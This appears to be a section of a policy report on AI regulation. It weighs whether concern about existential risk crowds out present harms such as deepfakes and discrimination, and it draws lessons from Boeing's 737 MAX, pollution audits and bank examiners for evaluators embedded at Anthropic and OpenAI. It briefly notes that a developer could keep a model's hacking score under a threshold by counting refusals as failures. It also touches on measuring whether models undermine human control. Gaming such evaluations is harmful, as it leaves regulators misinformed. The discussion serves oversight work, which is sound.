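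An official who worries about both present harms and existential risk often can't act on both. Suppose a legislator rates sexual deepfakes at nine and AI-assisted pandemics at six, but has enough staff for only one bill. Three companies have briefed her on pandemics and a think tank has sent her a draft, while nobody has written anything usable on deepfakes. She may well choose the pandemic bill without changing either rating. Hoes and Gilardi would then see no sign of distraction in her answers, even though present harms had dropped off her agenda.

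### Laws and official agendas

One way to measure legislators' attention is to count bills. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) classified 210 bills from 2025 that could affect private AI companies in the American states. Frontier models accounted for 2.9% of the bills and a separate AI safety category for 5.4%. Automated decisions in high-risk settings made up 11.7%, employment 9.6%, health 8.8% and chatbots 3.8%. Even if every AI safety bill had concerned catastrophe, those last four subjects would together have had about four times the share of frontier models and AI safety combined. The count also excludes changes to criminal law, which many states use to address deepfakes, another present harm.

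Enacted laws also address present harms more often than frontier safety. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* lists only one federal AI law affecting private companies between 2023 and 2025, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes. States enacted 109 AI laws in 2026 by 1 July. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) counts 14 on companion chatbots, which people use as friends or partners, and only one frontier safety bill close to enactment, in Illinois. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) also found that states were still passing laws on companion chatbots and deepfakes through May.

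Such totals depend on which laws are counted. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, find laws in only 12 states, including the two from 2025. Babwah Brennen's total is higher because it also includes similar laws. Most of the 12 laws take effect in 2027. The laws commonly require that chatbots disclose that they are AI, that operators have a plan for users in crisis, and that children get extra safeguards. In October 2026, New York added wider limits on how chatbots behave towards children, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

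Some of these measures address the Bletchley letter's concerns quite directly. In 2026 California's legislature passed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would forbid employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found no such ban in any other state. The bill was still awaiting the governor's decision in mid-September.

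California and New York passed the first two frontier laws and the first two companion chatbot laws, all in 2025. If frontier rules took up time that legislators would otherwise spend on present harms, these states should have done less about those harms than similar states, not more. Both are large states with active legislatures, so they might have done even more without the frontier bills, but there is no sign that one kind of law prevented the other.

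Among efforts to address present harms, those against discrimination have fared worst. No state enacted a new, free-standing law on high-risk automated decisions in 2025, and in 2026 Colorado greatly narrowed its 2024 law. Babwah Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination.

Existential risk is a poor explanation for this, because opponents of these laws did not argue that legislators should deal with extinction instead. Gluck and colleagues report that industry and free-market groups warned of lost innovation and competitiveness. Federal pressure probably mattered too. In December 2025, President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws that were not "minimally burdensome", but named child safety among the subjects states should remain free to regulate. This gave state legislators who wanted to act on a present harm good reason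 to regulate chatbots for children rather than biased hiring.

The case that attention to existential risk displaces present harms is stronger for the programmes in which officials work most closely with AI companies. Most of the Bletchley summit's sessions on risk covered frontier dangers, the EU's Code dropped discrimination from its mandatory list of risks, and the British and American testing institutes have moved away from bias. Even in these programmes, the causes are mixed. The chairs of the Code gave legal reasons for their decision, and new political priorities explain much of the change at the institutes.

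Counting laws would not reveal this kind of displacement. Suppose a government passes ten laws on deepfakes and chatbots, but its only team with access to unreleased models tests just for weapons and cyberattacks. Even with those laws, the government would probably not find out that a new model discriminated in some unfamiliar way until people had started using it.

### Research money

Funding for research on extreme risks has grown. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) cites $336 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy for AI safety research focused on alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. OpenAI has also funded outside research on controlling superhuman systems.

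*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examines how donors and researchers built the field of AI safety. It describes an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The community has its roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and in longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. The paper studies how the community sustains itself through online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

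They illustrate this with an invented student who joins a reading group, debates the future of AI on a forum, takes a job building language models, and then sees the same community's ideas influence journalists and policymakers. In 2022 a fund connected to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX helped the community grow by giving grants to many of these organisations and projects, and the growth continued after FTX went bankrupt.

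This account matters for official risk definitions because members of the community now work in companies, universities and policy organisations. An official who consults one expert from each may believe she has three independent opinions when all three learned to rank the dangers from the same community, and this could happen without any company planning it.

Ahmed and colleagues do not examine research on present harms in any depth, so their study can't show that this research lost money. Showing that would require knowing what the donors would have funded instead of AI safety. Donors in effective altruism also support work on tropical diseases and lab-grown meat. If they had not funded AI safety, they might have bought more malaria treatments rather than paid for studies of biased hiring.

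Grants for work on present harms also increased while the risk of extinction from AI was in the news. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work that includes AI's effects on rights, workers and democracy. These examples are too few to show how funding changed across the whole field, but they are evidence against a sudden loss of funding.

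Displacement is more plausible for public money, because a ministry with a fixed AI research budget has to choose between safety and fairness, while two unconnected foundations do not. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a forum post that relies on its author's own data, finds that governments overtook philanthropists as funders of AI safety around 2023. The same data suggest that funding and scientific attention seldom rise together, so more interest in one danger does not necessarily bring more funding.

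AI safety and AI ethics researchers also rarely work together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analyses 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and finds that more than 80% of collaborations stay within one field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how people worried about existential risk built their own institutions outside the universities. Because the fields share so few people, each can grow without taking staff from the other, but a government that hires from only one will get a narrower list of risks.

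### Which dangers companies prefer to discuss

Critics still hold that companies prefer to talk about catastrophe. The Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports that Bender told the BBC in May 2026 that the companies' message amounted to "look over here" rather than at environmental damage and the exploitation of workers. Companies' requests to regulators are a better guide to their priorities than their publicity, and some of those requests support the criticism. Google and Microsoft asked for discrimination to become an optional risk in the EU's Code but did not ask to change the catastrophic risks.

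At other times, companies have played down catastrophic risk. OpenAI's chief executive signed the extinction statement in 2023, but a year later the company opposed SB 1047, a bill that covered only catastrophe. OpenAI behaved more like a company that resists whichever duty is closest to becoming law, at least until 2026, when it asked for independent tests before release. A company that simply wanted officials to think about catastrophe instead of present harms should have welcomed the bill.

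Some companies have used the critics' argument. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers' announcement, notes that Meta's executives did not sign the extinction statement. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that AI's current problems deserved full attention and dismissed much of the rest as speculation. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, objected to the Bletchley summit's interest in doomsday scenarios. Both men may have been sincere, and Gebru and Bender's argument is no weaker for being convenient to a company. But in 2023 Meta was also lobbying in Brussels against duties to disclose copyrighted training material and report environmental impact, both of which concern present harms.

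## What older industries show about safeguards

Regulators depended on companies' technical knowledge long before AI, and governments have tried procedures to keep that dependence from giving companies control. For AI, Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding, stronger transparency and ethics requirements, and better access for civil society. Aviation, banking and American rulemaking provide some evidence of the benefits and drawbacks of such safeguards.

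### Equal access for public-interest groups

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined more than 30 American agency rules and almost 1,700 comments on them from 1994 to 2001. Anyone can comment on a proposed rule, which in principle gives a charity the same chance to change it as a company, but only business commenters had an important influence on the final rules. Business had more influence when it submitted a larger share of the comments.

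Companies can also lobby later, when the White House budget office reviews a rule. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules at this stage. A rule was more likely to change if only business groups had lobbied, but not if only public-interest groups had. Part of businesses' advantage comes from participating more. Wendy Wagner and two colleagues examined 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules on toxic substances. Regulated firms submitted the vast majority of the detailed comments and dominated the informal meetings, according to The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*.

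These studies don't show that the changes were bad. If a manufacturer points out that a proposed test doesn't work, the agency should fix it. But the studies suggest that a formal right to comment is not enough. Public-interest groups may do better with allies. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, the political scientist Maraam Dwidar reported that agencies change rules in response to comments, especially those from coalitions of different kinds of organisation.

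For AI, equal access would mean giving civil society groups seats at provider workshops and in the EU's Signatory Taskforce. Officials would then hear objections to a company's categories while they could still change them, which is also the purpose of tripartism. The main cost would be expert help for these groups, which Ayres and Braithwaite wanted the public to fund.

### Published minutes and drafts

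If minutes recorded who proposed each scenario for testing manipulation, other companies and outside researchers could object before it became standard. Minutes can also change what people are willing to say. In 1993, members of the committee that sets American interest rates learned that the Federal Reserve had kept transcripts of their meetings, and the Fed then agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. The economists Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat compared the discussions before and after this change. They found signs that members prepared better but also conformed more, and their measure of influence suggested that the better preparation mattered more.

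The EU is relying on a much less open process for its AI standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write "harmonised standards" for the AI Act. The European Ombudsman explains that companies can use such standards to show they comply with the law. A standard can therefore determine what a legal requirement means in practice, much as the Code of Practice does.

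Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. According to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, the group alleged that the two organisations publish no minutes, don't have to disclose who writes the standards, and don't represent interests in a balanced way. The group had raised similar points earlier, and the *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) called transparency "a key principle" of standardisation. The Commission sent Anjinho a detailed reply in February 2026 and let her office inspect documents. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* listed the inquiry as still open when she presented her annual report that year.

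Because the Code of Practice is public, a member of the European Parliament was able to notice that it seems to exempt providers, in some circumstances, from the AI Act's requirement to keep information on their models' energy consumption up to date. The Commission replied that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate, and did not accept that it had the power to correct the discrepancy. In the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, Ombudswoman Anjinho, who is conducting an inquiry into the Code, asked the Commission to explain that position and to meet her office by 20 March 2026.

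Minutes of some meetings between regulators and AI companies would have to leave out details about weapons, and a company might be less willing to discuss an embarrassing test result if its competitors could read about it the next week. Officials could publish most minutes after a delay, as the Federal Reserve does, but they would have to publish minutes of meetings about a list of risks before the list became final.

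### Government expertise and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing staff had done much of the certification work on the aircraft under a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) programme that lets authorised employees of a manufacturer act on the agency's behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees belonged to the programme, and the FAA office that oversaw them had only a few dozen staff.

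Aircraft engineers classify each possible failure by how severe its effects would be, and the more severe the class, the rarer the failure must be.

| Class | Maximum rate per flight hour | For this fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 10 a year |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 years |

Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". If it had chosen "catastrophic", the software could not have depended on a single sensor, because no single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe. In choosing "major", Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within seconds. A House of Representatives committee found in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had described the result as catastrophic, but Boeing had not told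 the FAA.

The committee also published minutes of a 2013 meeting at which Boeing staff worried that describing MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and pilot training. They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. A Boeing employee authorised to represent the FAA agreed.

The FAA had set the classes and the failure rates, but Boeing supplied the assumption that determined which class applied. AI companies can have similar influence. A government may set the level at which hacking skill becomes dangerous, but a company can keep its model's score below that level by counting refusals as failed attempts. Governments that set official definitions therefore need someone who can question the assumptions behind a score.

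More expertise might not have been enough in Boeing's case. The company admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and even excellent engineers can't assess a test they don't know about. Expertise is also expensive. The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Congress kept delegation, but a 2020 law requires the FAA to check a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots before delegating approval of critical design features. An AI regulator could similarly let companies run most tests but decide for itself how to classify the results.

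### Who pays the evaluator

An evaluator who depends on a company for money has a reason to report what the company wants to hear. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. They randomly selected some factories for a system that assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others repeat some of their measurements.

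Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met a standard. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution. The new system changed several things at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of funding.

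Some AI evaluators already refuse payment from the companies they assess. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the nonprofit is taking no money for the work, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Donations remove the most direct conflict of interest, but donors may have their own strong views about which AI risks matter. A levy on developers, paid into a fund that a public body controls, would come closer to the Gujarat system. Developers would still pay, but they could not withdraw the money after a bad report or choose a more lenient evaluator.

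### Resident bank examiners and rotation

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". He cited as a precedent bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Examiners who spend years inside a bank can learn things that its formal reports leave out, but they may also come to share the bankers' view of which risks are serious.

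After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to examine how it had supervised large banks. In his 2009 report, staff described excessive deference to the banks and a fear of speaking up within the Fed. One employee told the reviewers, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." The report drew on interviews at one institution shortly after the crisis, so it can't establish how much this deference contributed to the crisis. But it is unusually direct evidence for Kwak's theory of cultural capture, because people inside the regulator described it themselves.

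Rotation limits how close an examiner gets to a bank, and it also means a successor may discover what the first examiner overlooked. Andrew Hertzberg, Jose Liberti and Daniel Paravisini (2010) studied this effect at a commercial bank that regularly reassigned its loan officers. When officers expected to hand over a borrower, their reports became more accurate and contained more bad news, because admitting a problem did less harm to their careers than having a successor find it.

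Federal and state agencies take turns examining many American banks on a fixed schedule. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues (2014) found that federal examiners downgraded a bank's rating about twice as often as state examiners did. They found no evidence that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for industry jobs. Alternating between agencies revealed a difference in standards that might have stayed hidden if each bank had only one supervisor.

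Regulators can lose knowledge when they rotate staff. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that a 2011 reorganisation of the New York team supervising JPMorgan Chase had caused a significant loss of institutional knowledge. In 2012, the bank lost more than $6 billion on trades made in London by an office whose risks the team had identified years earlier.

In AI, an evaluator who moved from Anthropic to OpenAI would have to learn new tools and would take confidential knowledge to a direct competitor. It might be easier to keep the evaluators in place and have a second team from another organisation repeat part of their work. The evaluators would then feel some of the pressure that the loan officers felt, but more people would have access to secrets.

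### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six evaluators have company equipment and workspace. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* said that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside OpenAI.

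The terms matter because whoever controls publication also controls what officials and the public can learn. The table compares three of the arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, for six staff | Within an agreed scope, for six staff over four months | A handful of models and selected evaluations, for six weeks |
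| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for some sensitive findings | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | Anthropic has no veto | Staff conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

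*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic has no veto. This was a change from METR's earlier work, in which *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

A right to redact can matter a great deal even without a veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still tell readers that evidence had been redacted and which of its conclusions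 depended on that evidence.

The access still revealed a disagreement about one of Anthropic's own thresholds. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". But the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

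An official relying on the August report could not have known how close the estimate was. METR's work provided that information only about three months later, and outsiders could not check most of the evidence. METR relied on records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

OpenAI's terms are stricter in several ways. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access, and can ask assessors to delay publication. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet and that it expects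 to deepen the relationships.

Some of the terms do protect the assessors. Transluce will publish a record of which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) let Apollo report when OpenAI won't confirm something an employee has said, and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. These rights let readers know when a company has withheld something.

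Bank examiners differ from outside AI evaluators in their legal authority. A bank can't expel its examiners, and they can demand records and help force it to change its practices. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Until a law guarantees access, an evaluator who wants to keep hers has a reason to avoid a serious dispute with the company, and that incentive can affect the reports a regulator depends on.

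### Disclosure of conflicts

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges considers these ties closer than the rules for financial auditors would allow. Disclosure lets officials account for such ties, just as the regulator in Crawford and Sobel's model could learn from a company whose bias she knew.

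People are not very good at making that allowance. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), participants guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. These advisers suggested about $20 on average when their conflict of interest was secret and about $24 when the participants knew about it. The participants' guesses also rose slightly, so disclosure left them worse informed. The advisers may have felt freer to exaggerate once they had given a warning, or expected people to discount what they said.

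Disclosure therefore works better for deciding who should not give advice. The Commission could have used it to settle, before drafting of the EU's Code began, whether its consultants had unacceptable ties, a question that later led to the complaint described in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025). Someone also has to enforce the rules. Anjinho reviewed moves between public and outside jobs at 15 EU agencies and found that only four monitored whether former staff obeyed the restrictions on their new work, The Brussels Times reports.

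Strict rules would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best, including former company researchers such as Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving. A regulator could hire such people to design tests but keep them out of decisions about their former employers. It would then need enough other experts to make those decisions.

### Where the older cases fit badly

Aviation and banking regulators mostly agree with the companies about what counts as a disaster. An aircraft crash is easy to recognize, and unpaid loans eventually appear in a bank's accounts, so regulators can argue about how likely these events are without arguing about whether to count them. Two crashes less than five months apart made the error in Boeing's classification undeniable.

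AI regulators have no such agreement on some of the risks they have listed. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful models might try to undermine human control. An evaluator with complete access could therefore see everything a company sees and still not know how large the risk is. Cotra worries that people are talking about "auditing" before the science can support it. AI evaluators often have to help invent the rules they apply, whereas financial auditors compare accounts with established ones.

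Evaluators who do that also gain influence over official definitions, because they choose what to measure and regulators may later adopt a measure because it already exists. The first assessments at OpenAI concentrate on alignment, safeguards and monitoring during training and internal use. Officials will probably learn more from them about loss of control, but not about discrimination. If governments want embedded evaluators to inform them about a wider range of risks, someone other than the company and the evaluators will have to choose part of what the evaluators examine.
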